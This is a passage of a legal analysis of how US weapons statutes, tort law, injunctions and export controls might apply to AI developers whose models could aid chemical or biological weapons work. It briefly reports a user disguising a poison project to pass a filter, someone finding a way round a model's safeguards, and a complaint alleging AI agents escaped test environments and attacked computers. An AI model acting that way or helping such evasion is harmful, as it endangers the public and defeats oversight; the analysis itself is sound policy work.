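Suppose a company runs its model on its own servers, filters requests and closes suspicious accounts. A user disguises a poison project as drug research and gets past the filter. The company has helped, perhaps a great deal, but no employee knows what the project is for, so none of the offences above fits. The company's safeguards would also count in its favour, as Cox's warnings and suspensions did. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about purpose in its venom and toxin cases.

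Monitoring carries some legal risk, because a company that looks for misuse will sometimes find it. Suppose an employee reads a conversation in which a user describes a plan to poison colleagues and asks how to make the poison. The employee reports it, but a manager keeps the account open because the customer pays well. The model then gives the user more help, and the user makes the poison.

This company and the manager could both face a charge under section 229(a)(2). Someone at the company knew who the user was, what the user wanted and that the help was continuing. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* could not show this. If the user worked alone on a virus instead, prosecutors would turn to section 2339A or 842(p).

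The company would argue that it had only failed to close an account. *Taamneh* supports this defense, since the justices found no duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illegal ends. But the defense is weak if the model kept writing instructions after the warning, because each new response was further help. A court might view the defense more favorably if the model had refused every request after the warning, or had answered only harmless ones.

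Most real warnings will be much vaguer. An automated filter may flag thousands of conversations a day, nearly all of them innocent, and an unread flag is weak evidence that the developer knew of any misuse. Resold access weakens that evidence further. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the users came through a reselling platform, which put Anthropic in roughly the position of the gunmakers with their distributors, or of Cox with the smaller internet companies it supplied. Resale becomes a weaker excuse once a developer learns that a particular reseller serves weapons researchers.

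### Releasing the weights

An open-weight release is closer to selling a product than to running a service, because the developer never sees what users ask. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) criticised the *Cox* majority for ignoring the distinction between products and services. A company that sold video recorders in the 1980s had no further dealings with its customers and could not know which of them would copy films illegally. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it may later learn that a specific user is breaking the law and then has to decide what to do.

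On that reasoning, prosecutors would have to prove what an open-weight developer knew when it published the model. The developer would rarely know of any particular poisoner at that point. If it learned of a planned attack a month later, it could call the police but could not recall copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

The form of release that gives a developer the least control also gives it the least exposure to these criminal laws. This odd result follows from building the offences around knowledge of a particular crime. A developer could still break the law by publishing with a bad purpose. If someone trained a model on toxins and posted it to a forum of violent extremists with a message urging them to use it, section 842(p) would apply even if the person posting it knew none of them by name.

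### Do a company's own safety tests prove that it knew?

Developers now publish documents that a prosecutor might use as evidence against them. Anthropic, for example, places Mythos 5.1 above the lower of its two thresholds, the one for known chemical and biological weapons. The prosecutor would argue that the company knew what the model could do, sold access to it anyway, and therefore knowingly assisted whoever misused it.

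A developer can know what its model is capable of without knowing what a particular customer is doing. Suppose one user in ten million wants a weapon and the model has 100 million users. The developer should expect about ten such users, and the chance that there are none is below one in 20,000. It can be practically certain that somebody will try to misuse the model, but it still doesn't know who, when or with what result. The gunmakers were in much the same position, and the Supreme Court did not think such knowledge was enough for liability.

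A developer's own tests may even help its defence in a case about a novel agent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. A company could use such a finding to argue that it had no reason to expect its model to give serious help with an unlisted poison. Developers also run some tests with the safeguards off, so the results can overstate the help an ordinary customer would get.

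Test results would be most damaging to a company that had also received a specific warning. The manager who kept the poisoner's account open might claim to have thought the model's answers were too poor to matter. An internal report showing that the model gave expert-level advice on that subject would make the claim hard to believe and help to prove that the assistance was substantial.

If tests alone could prove knowledge, the safest course for a company would be to stop testing. Conscious avoidance, which courts also call wilful blindness, limits that tactic only slightly. Cancelling a test because early results looked alarming might qualify, but never planning one probably would not. In a 2011 patent case that Ochoa quotes, the Supreme Court held that neither recklessness nor negligence is enough. The defendant would also need to have avoided learning specifically that a customer was making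 a weapon.

### Lawsuits and investigations over other harms

The civil cases of 2025 and 2026 have been about suicide, violence and delusion rather than weapons, but they raise the same question of when a company is liable for what a user did.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the theory.

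OpenAI faces many more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in a California court in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the boy had misused the product in breach of its terms. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The Adams case is closer to a weapons case because the victim was not the user.

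The closest example is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police, and families of victims have sued. Their claims depend on whether a company that has spotted a dangerous user must do more than close the account. They do not have to prove that OpenAI wanted to help the attacker. A court would face the same question about the company's duty if a banned user went on to make a poison elsewhere.

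Prosecutors have also begun investigations involving chatbots. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In France, police searched the Paris offices of the social network X in February 2026, in an investigation that extends to sexual images produced by its chatbot, Grok. Opening an investigation requires far less than proving a crime, and Florida prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving knowledge unless somebody at OpenAI was aware of the conversations at the time.

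### Negligence, and protection for companies that test

A victim of a chemical or biological attack would probably sue a developer for negligence, and would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Neither *Taamneh* nor *Smith & Wesson* would settle such a case. The statute in *Taamneh* required knowing assistance. In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting to overcome the immunity Congress has given gunmakers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of guns. AI developers have no equivalent federal immunity. They might invoke the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is poorly suited to text that a company's own model generated.

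A company's tests matter much more in a negligence suit, because the plaintiff has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and a report that a model can help amateurs make weapons is good evidence of that. Releasing the weights could also count against the company, since it gives up the power to correct a mistake. The plaintiff's main difficulty would be proving causation. Someone else's deliberate crime can break the causal chain between carelessness and injury, unless the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The company would also argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, and the court would then have to weigh the disputed evidence on uplift.

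Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules, including for unreasonable design and failure to warn. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, goes further. It proposes strict liability for some AI harms, which would remove the need to prove carelessness. It also proposes punitive damages for smaller harms that came close to catastrophe, because a company that had killed thousands of people could never pay for it afterwards. Such damages address a weakness of negligence law for weapons, though juries would have to put a price on disasters that did not happen.

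Other proposals would protect companies that take precautions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harms. It expressly covers a criminal's use of a model to create a chemical or biological weapon. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

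The Illinois approach gives developers too much protection, because a careless company can publish a report as easily as a careful one. Certification is better in principle, but certifiers can mostly test only for known dangers, so they face the same difficulty with novel agents as the officials who write control lists. Independent audits may be part of the answer, since they could give courts a standard of care without promising immunity to every company that passes. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

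A narrower protection would address the testing problem directly. Since 2005, federal law has kept certain reports that hospitals make about their own errors out of malpractice suits, so that hospitals will keep making them. Patients can still prove the same facts from other evidence. Congress could treat dangerous-capability tests the same way. The protection would need an exception for a company that received a bad result and released the model without acting on it, because that result is the best evidence of what the company did wrong.

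## Could the weapons statutes be used to license AI models?

The two American weapons statutes almost certainly could not be used to license AI models, if a licence means permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. Neither statute sets a test for models or authorizes an agency to apply one. Both let the federal government ask a court to stop forbidden conduct before anyone gets hurt, and the Justice Department might use that power against a model built for weapons work or a developer that ignored a specific warning.

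### Two sections that let the government sue first

BWATA and the CWCIA each allow the government to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Anyone who disobeys it can be fined or jailed for contempt of court. The government doesn't have to charge anyone with a crime first, and it only has to prove its facts on the balance of probabilities.

Section 177, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers biological weapons. Its chemical counterpart is section 229D.

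| Ground for an injunction | Section 177, biological | Section 229D, chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Whatever section 175 prohibits | Whatever section 229 prohibits |
| Earlier steps | Preparation, solicitation, attempt, threat or conspiracy | Preparation or solicitation |
| Material with no apparent peaceful justification | Covered, unless the defendant shows a peaceful purpose and a reasonable type and quantity | No such ground |

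Congress made a drafting error in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 229D* (2021). The section allows an injunction against preparing for conduct prohibited "under section 229 or 229D", so it refers to itself, and the editors could only note that the error is in the original. The error should do no harm because the reference to section 229 is clear, although the Gibbs case shows that a bad cross-reference can have serious consequences.

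The government has to prove the least under the last ground in the table. If an automated laboratory had a freezer full of an unlisted toxin that nobody could explain, the government could seek an order under section 177 without proving anyone's intent, and the laboratory would have to justify the toxin. But this ground applies only to biological agents, toxins and delivery systems. Section 178 defines a delivery system as a vector or as equipment specifically designed to deliver or disseminate an agent, which does not cover a model that designs a toxin.

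### From a lawsuit to a licence

In its 2024 memorandum, LawAI described how these sections might serve as a licensing system but did not recommend using them that way.

The argument for licensing begins with the bans on knowingly assisting weapons work. Publicly releasing a model that is useful for making weapons might count as such assistance or an attempt at it, and creating the model might count as preparation. The government can seek an injunction against any of these, so it could sue to keep a dangerous model off the market. If it won once or twice, other developers would probably show their test results to the Justice Department before a release to avoid being sued. The department's lawyers might ask for stronger safeguards, and their agreement not to sue would then work much like a license.

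The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, already regulates in roughly this way. It has reached data security settlements that commit individual companies to better practices and outside audits. LawAI suggests that similar settlements with AI developers could serve as a stopgap. But the FTC can rely on the broad word "unfair", while the Justice Department would have to fit each model into the definition of a serious crime.

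LawAI had little faith in using the weapons statutes to license AI models. Its memorandum ranks eleven groups of legal powers by how useful they might be for overseeing AI. The two weapons statutes share tenth place, and the Select Agent Program comes last.

### Preparation appears in both statutes

LawAI makes its argument about the word "preparation" only for chemical weapons, but the word has also been in section 177 since the U.S. Congress passed the original Act. The government could therefore make the same argument about a biological AI model, subject to the gap in BWATA for help given to a lone user.

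The word "preparation" might extend the government's power from releasing a model back to training it. If releasing a model is assistance, then building it for release could be preparation to assist.

A developer would answer that people prepare for things they mean to do themselves. A shop that stocks ladders is not preparing for burglaries, even if the owner knows burglars use them. The government might reply that section 177 allows an injunction against "the preparation" without expressly requiring the same person to commit the crime. That reading would let a court stop anybody whose work makes a later crime easier, including a textbook publisher, and it is hard to reconcile with Congress's statement that the Act does not restrain peaceful research.

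Preparation is much more useful as grounds for a court order against users. If someone has designed a toxin for a poisoning but only saved the file, a court could order them to stop, even if they have not done enough to be charged with attempt. This may be the most practical remedy in either statute for the digital steps, though the government would need evidence of the designer's intent.

### The cost of winning

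LawAI's doubt about the word "knowingly" applies to civil suits too, because both injunction sections refer to the conduct that the criminal sections prohibit, including the required mental state. The government would still have to prove the same facts, though the lower burden of proof would make that easier.

A suit can, however, give a developer knowledge it lacked. If the government's court papers identify a customer who is working on a nerve agent, the developer can no longer claim not to know about that customer, and a judge could reasonably order it to close the account. The same evidence would not justify denying everyone else access to the model.

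A broader order would also widen criminal liability. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a statute with both criminal and civil uses must mean the same thing in both. If releasing a capable model were knowing assistance for the purposes of an injunction, it would also be knowing assistance in a prosecution under section 175, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Companies that had already released comparable models could be guilty of that crime. This consequence would give a judge a strong reason to read the words narrowly, and the rule of lenity also supports a narrow reading.

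LawAI found no precedent for a suit under either section against a dual-use tool that somebody else might misuse. The lack of precedent is a weaker objection than the one about knowledge, since every remedy has a first case. But the government would need strong facts to bring that first case, and it would need them quickly. To block a release while a lawsuit is pending, it would have to show under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that it is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour one. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that test to a federal agency because Congress had not clearly provided a different one.

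The developer would cite the trials in which AI barely helped novices in the laboratory, and the government would answer that the models tested are out of date. The judge might have only weeks to decide a question on which specialists still disagree. Even that may be too slow for an open-weight model, because neither statute requires a developer to announce a release in advance, and the government might first hear of the model when people were already downloading it.

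### Nobody to run the system

According to LawAI, a systematic licensing regime would need new regulations, because the existing ones don't cover AI models. But sections 177 and 229D only allow the United States to sue; they don't give any official the power to write regulations. Unless another statute provides that power, the Justice Department would have to go to court over one model at a time.

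The judge would then have to write the rules. Federal procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so an order that only told a company not to assist weapons makers would probably be too vague. A useful order would need to specify which requests the model must refuse, how reliably its filters must work and who tests them. It would also need to cover later versions of the model. Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 was out of date by November, and few lawsuits are resolved that quickly.

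A court order binds the company being sued and those acting with it. A competitor with a more dangerous model could carry on until the government sued it too, perhaps before a judge with different ideas about filters. Courts have developed good rules case by case in other fields, including negligence, but they had injuries to examine. Here they would have to base safety standards on predictions about what a model might help someone do.

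### Why the chemical regulations don't cover tools

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does run a permit-like system under chemical weapons law. It administers parts 710 to 721 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which carry out much of the CWC's declaration and inspection system in American industry. LawAI points out that these rules restrict only the production or import of certain chemicals and do not cover tools that might help someone make a weapon. Section 712.2, for example, limits what companies may do with Schedule 1 chemicals, and section 713.1 restricts imports of Schedule 2 chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

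The regulations concentrate on materials because the United States has to make declarations to the OPCW and admit its inspectors. An inspector at a factory can compare the drums in a warehouse with the company's records, but has no similar way to check how many poisons an AI model could design.

The rules cover some unlisted chemicals, but only at industrial scale. Under the treaty's thresholds, which the American rules follow, a plant generally has to be declared if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A laboratory that made 30 grams of a new, unlisted nerve agent, a millionth of the lower threshold, would not have to declare it to the Commerce Department, though it would be committing a crime under section 229 if it had a weapon purpose.

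Commerce would need authority from Congress to regulate design tools, so it could not create a licence for AI simply by adding the word "software" to its existing rules. Its separate powers over some software and data come from export law.

### Could the Select Agent Program cover software?

The health department has a better claim to rule-making power. Under section 262a(b) of title 42, it must establish and enforce "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents and toxins for terrorism or any other criminal purpose. LawAI notes that the department's regulations under this subsection deal only with transfers, such as one laboratory sending a listed virus to another. But a broad reading might support other precautions, because a model that taught a terrorist to make a listed virus would, in a sense, provide access to it.

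The best-developed argument for a broad reading concerned gene synthesis rather than AI models. In *The Code of Life and Death* (2023), Braden Leach used the subsection's text and legislative history to argue that the department could require gene synthesis companies to check customers' orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. LawAI considered extending this reading to AI, and thought the department lacked the resources and expertise to oversee frontier models generally but might be able to run a system for advanced models that specialise in work such as drug discovery and gene editing.

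Leach's proposal fits the statute much better than a licence for AI does. A synthesis company ships physical DNA that a customer might turn into a listed virus, so checking the order controls access in a fairly ordinary sense. A model supplies designs and advice, but the user still has to obtain the materials and do the work. The subsection's heading, "Regulation of transfers of listed agents and toxins", also counts against the broader reading. Courts don't treat a heading as the rule itself, but they consult it when the text is unclear.

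The list is a further obstacle, because a tool that designed only novel agents would not give anyone access to a listed one. A general biology model might be able to help with both listed and novel agents, so a licence that the department justified by pointing to anthrax could also cover novel agents. The department would then be defending the rule in court by citing the danger from listed agents, even though it had adopted the rule largely because of the danger from novel ones.

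LawAI found mixed signs of how the department sees its powers. In 2022 guidance, its preparedness office seemed to assume that the department had some authority over synthetic "novel high-risk pathogens". But the department generally appears to read section 262a too narrowly to take on AI oversight.

### How courts treat an agency that stretches an old statute

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently, which helped agencies defend ambitious readings. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's experience may persuade them.

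*Loper Bright* still lets agencies make the choices Congress has delegated to them. The health department would argue that Congress told it to establish safeguards and left the details to its judgment. This argument works for choices between locks, guards and background checks at a laboratory. But the courts would decide whether a safeguard can be a permit to train an AI model, because that question concerns the limits of the department's power.

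An agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance also needs "clear congressional authorization" under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). It cannot rely on vague or rarely used language. Licensing the AI industry would surely qualify as a major question, and section 262a(b) does not mention software.

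The health department has already lost a similar case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords from evicting tenants in much of the country, relying on a 1944 law that allows measures necessary to prevent the spread of disease. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court found that the government had almost certainly exceeded its authority. The law gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, which suggested that Congress had more direct measures in mind. Evictions could plausibly spread infection, since people who lose their homes often move in with others. The connection between training a model and access to a listed virus is even less direct.

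LawAI predicts that courts would strike down a licensing regime that rested on section 262a(b) alone, and the case law supports it. A narrower rule would be more likely to survive. The department already sets security requirements for laboratories that hold select agents, and it could plausibly require those laboratories to control which AI agents can operate equipment that contains a listed pathogen. That would help guard against unauthorised access, but it would cover only laboratories' use of AI, not the development or release of models.

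*Loper Bright* makes little difference to the injunction route, because courts did not defer to prosecutors' readings of criminal statutes even before that 2024 decision. *Bond* is the more serious obstacle, because using section 229 to approve AI models would stretch the statute further than the reading the justices rejected.

### What a working licence would need

A licensing scheme needs a rule for when a licence is required, a standard for granting one, someone to examine applications, a way to appeal, and a penalty for acting without a licence. Existing weapons law provides some of these, mostly for materials.

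| Part of a licence | Sections 177 and 229D | Commerce's chemical regulations | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government learns of the conduct and sues | Making or importing certain chemicals, or industrial-scale production | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent |
| Standard | Mainly the wording of the criminal offence | Purpose, quantity and country | Security and safety rules for laboratories |
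| Examiner | None beforehand, then a judge | Bureau of Industry and Security | Health or agriculture department |
| Appeal | A higher court | Within the government, then the courts | Within the department, then the courts |
| Penalty | Contempt of court | Fines | Fines, and prison for some violations |
| Reaches a model? | Only if training or releasing it is forbidden conduct or preparation for it | No | Not on the department's present reading |

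The largest gap in the injunction sections, 177 and 229D, is that they don't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A drug company must produce evidence and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine in the United States, and it bears the cost of any delay. An AI developer may release its model unless the government discovers a problem, gathers evidence and persuades a judge to stop it. The sections also give the government no routine power to demand the developer's test results before it sues.

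The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before deployment or ordering a company to stop. It proposes that government-licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards, working towards safety outcomes that the government defines. This would provide an examiner and the beginnings of a standard, but the weapons statutes would not require a developer to hire or obey such an auditor.

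### An attempt to stop development under consumer law

In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That order would be far broader than the weapons statutes could plausibly support. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

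Biological weapons are a secondary part of the nonprofits' lawsuit against AI companies. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is mostly about AI agents that escaped their test environments and attacked other people's computers. It also alleges that the companies themselves describe catastrophic risks from their technology, including AI-enabled bioweapons. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks and developing AI that improves itself. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or property.

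This route avoids two limits of the weapons statutes. Only the United States can sue under section 177 or 229D, but private groups can use the California law if they have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted that general kind of loss in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

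The nonprofits may also have less to prove about what the companies knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. The state did not have to show that they knew which child would be poisoned. General awareness of danger, which is too little for a weapons offence, could therefore be important evidence. That helps explain why the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes so many executives. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

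The lead paint had already contaminated homes, whereas the nonprofits are asking the court to act largely on predictions. The judge would also have to decide which models count as new or advanced, and what evidence would ever be enough to lift the order. Unlike a licence, a simple freeze gives a careful developer no way to get permission.

Two sets of lawsuits by states come closer to a licence. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over children's safety and misleading claims about ChatGPT. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human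 values. Such an order would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does, but judges have no agreed test of alignment to apply. Even a model that is well aligned in most respects could help a convincing liar design a poison.

The Florida case may already have had some effect. Bot Mutiny, citing a Reuters report, writes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The timing alone doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. In mid-November, Florida's motion was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. If any of these cases leads to lasting conditions on training, it will most likely be through a settlement, because the companies and the plaintiffs could agree on auditors and technical tests that a judge would struggle to devise.

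## Can export controls license models, and does free speech stand in the way?

Export controls come closer than the weapons statutes to licensing AI models. They let an agency require a licence in advance, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users worldwide. But export controls mostly apply when something or someone foreign is involved, and they exempt most material that anyone can download. A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would also face a free speech challenge. Courts would probably accept a narrow requirement with clear standards and quick appeals, though they have never settled how much free speech protection model weights deserve.

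### Lists, knowledge and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most American export licensing under a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR control certain pathogens and toxins by name. They also control "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a company's proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or ricin. Emailing that information to a laboratory abroad can be an export even if no organism is sent.

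The list also covers some organisms that carry genetic material from listed ones, so a slightly altered version of a listed virus is usually still controlled. It doesn't cover a toxin unrelated to anything on the list, or the information needed to make that toxin.

Section 744.4, the catch-all rule on chemical and biological weapons, applies to unlisted items depending on what the exporter knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. A company that notices something odd about a customer must resolve its suspicion before going ahead.

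Section 744.6 regulates people instead of items. Without authorisation, a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the country) may not support chemical or biological weapons work. Support includes any service the person knows may assist or benefit such work, even if the software involved is foreign or free to download.

Section 744.6 is broader than the assistance clause in BWATA. An American developer that knew a lone user abroad was making a virus as a weapon, and kept answering the user's questions, could break section 744.6 even though the user is neither a state nor an organization. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The section's reach is less clear when the user is also American. Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as covering weapons work in the United States as well as abroad, while CSET lists purely domestic activity among the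 things export rules do not or could not cover. The rule refers to weapons work anywhere in the world, which supports Bloomfield and colleagues' reading, but a judge might still hesitate to treat a conversation within the United States as an export matter.

BIS can tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence, even if the company lacks the knowledge that would otherwise trigger the requirement. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

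A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's home country. The EAR exclude published material, meaning information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. BIS has narrowed that exclusion before, by keeping control of certain encryption software and, in a 2020 rule, of files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It could try to write a similar exception for biological model weights.

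The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover military items, including biological agents specifically designed or modified for military use. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, almost any transfer of the related technical data to a foreign person needs the department's approval, and the exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover biological agents.

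| Rule | Trigger | Novel agents | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | The item or technology is listed | Only if altered from a listed agent | Not covered |
| Section 744.4 | The exporter knows of a weapons use | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 744.6 | A US person knows of a weapons use | Covered | Covered |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS gives notice | Can be covered | Only if BIS restricts a person's activity |
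| ITAR | The item is on the arms list | Covered in part | Not covered |

### The weights rule that nobody enforced

The weights are the part of a model that best fits export law, because they are a file that can cross a border. But the ordinary biological entries on the control list don't describe the weights of a general chatbot, which are useful for nearly everything. The entries would better fit a tool trained only to design variants of a listed toxin.

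In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added an export control entry for model weights, 4E091. The entry applied at first to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open-weight models were exempt.

The exemption for open weights also exempted some closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was above the basic threshold. The control would therefore have narrowed each time somebody released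 a better open model.

Exempting open-weight models makes sense for protecting a commercial or military lead, since there is little point in restricting the export of something a rival can download. It makes less sense for preventing weapons, since a developer cannot monitor or cut off the users of an open-weight model. A threshold of 10^26 operations also misses specialised biology models. The genome models that King's team used to build sixteen bacterial viruses took far less computing power to train, and their weights are open.

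The rule addressed training indirectly. BIS warned companies that rent out computing power to treat it as a red flag if a customer headquartered outside a group of favoured countries wanted to train a model covered by the new entry. It did so because the finished weights might leave the country, and the company could then have aided a violation.

BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026. BIS's summary of the new rule lists controls on advanced chips and data centres, but none on model weights. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China. BIS justifies this partly by the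 risk that such companies could train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, but an American company needs no licence to train the same model in the United States.

In separate guidance, BIS warns that it may add foreign parties to its blacklist, the Entity List, for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction, even if the parties have broken no export rule. This penalizes a kind of training, but it affects foreign firms that depend on American goods, not American developers.

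### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This is the closest the United States has come to licensing a model. The department was concerned about hacking, after a report that someone had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everybody.

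According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented.

Commerce's reasoning was new in treating the model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had previously reasoned that nothing is exported when a foreign customer runs software on an American company's servers but never receives the underlying technology or source code.

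Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sides with the older view. A user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But engineers can also reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, and the EAR don't treat giving someone the program as a deemed export of its source code. The comparison is good and leaves Commerce with a weak case on remote use. Congress seems to have seen the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access, and the bill was still pending in June.

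Commerce also based its ban on foreign nationals from every country partly on section 744.22, an awkward choice because that section concerns military intelligence users in certain countries. An order about biological weapons could avoid that problem by relying on section 744.4, which applies to weapons work anywhere and has its own "is informed" power. Commerce would still have to show that using a model remotely is an export.

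Section 744.6 might avoid that difficulty too. It covers what American companies do, so BIS could try to require a licence for the service of answering certain biology questions for foreign users, without treating the answers as exports. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict Americans from helping with advanced chipmaking in China. Section 744.6 is probably the strongest basis in export law for licensing access to a model. It would be harder to defend if BIS applied it to millions of ordinary customers and had no reason to think that more than a handful were interested in weapons.

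No court ruled on whether the controls were lawful. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. A legal technology company with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

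The order worked very fast, faster than an injunction under the weapons statutes could. But it was a poor model for a licence, because the letter was confidential and gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write meaningful standards and a defined process.

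### When an answer is the export

A narrower theory avoids the dispute over remote access by treating the model's answer, rather than the model, as the export. When a user in another country asks a question and the reply contains controlled technology, the developer has sent that information abroad.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls can cover a model's outputs, and that the company that built and deployed the model is the most plausible exporter. On its reasoning, the EAR and ITAR define controlled information by what it is useful for, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The user can't be the exporter because the user is the recipient, whereas the company decides who may use the model and which safeguards it has. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a user tricking the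 model would not automatically excuse the company.

The exclusion for published material protects many answers, since models often repeat what is already public. It doesn't protect all of them, because a model can combine scattered facts into something no source contains, and a reply to one user is not available to the public.

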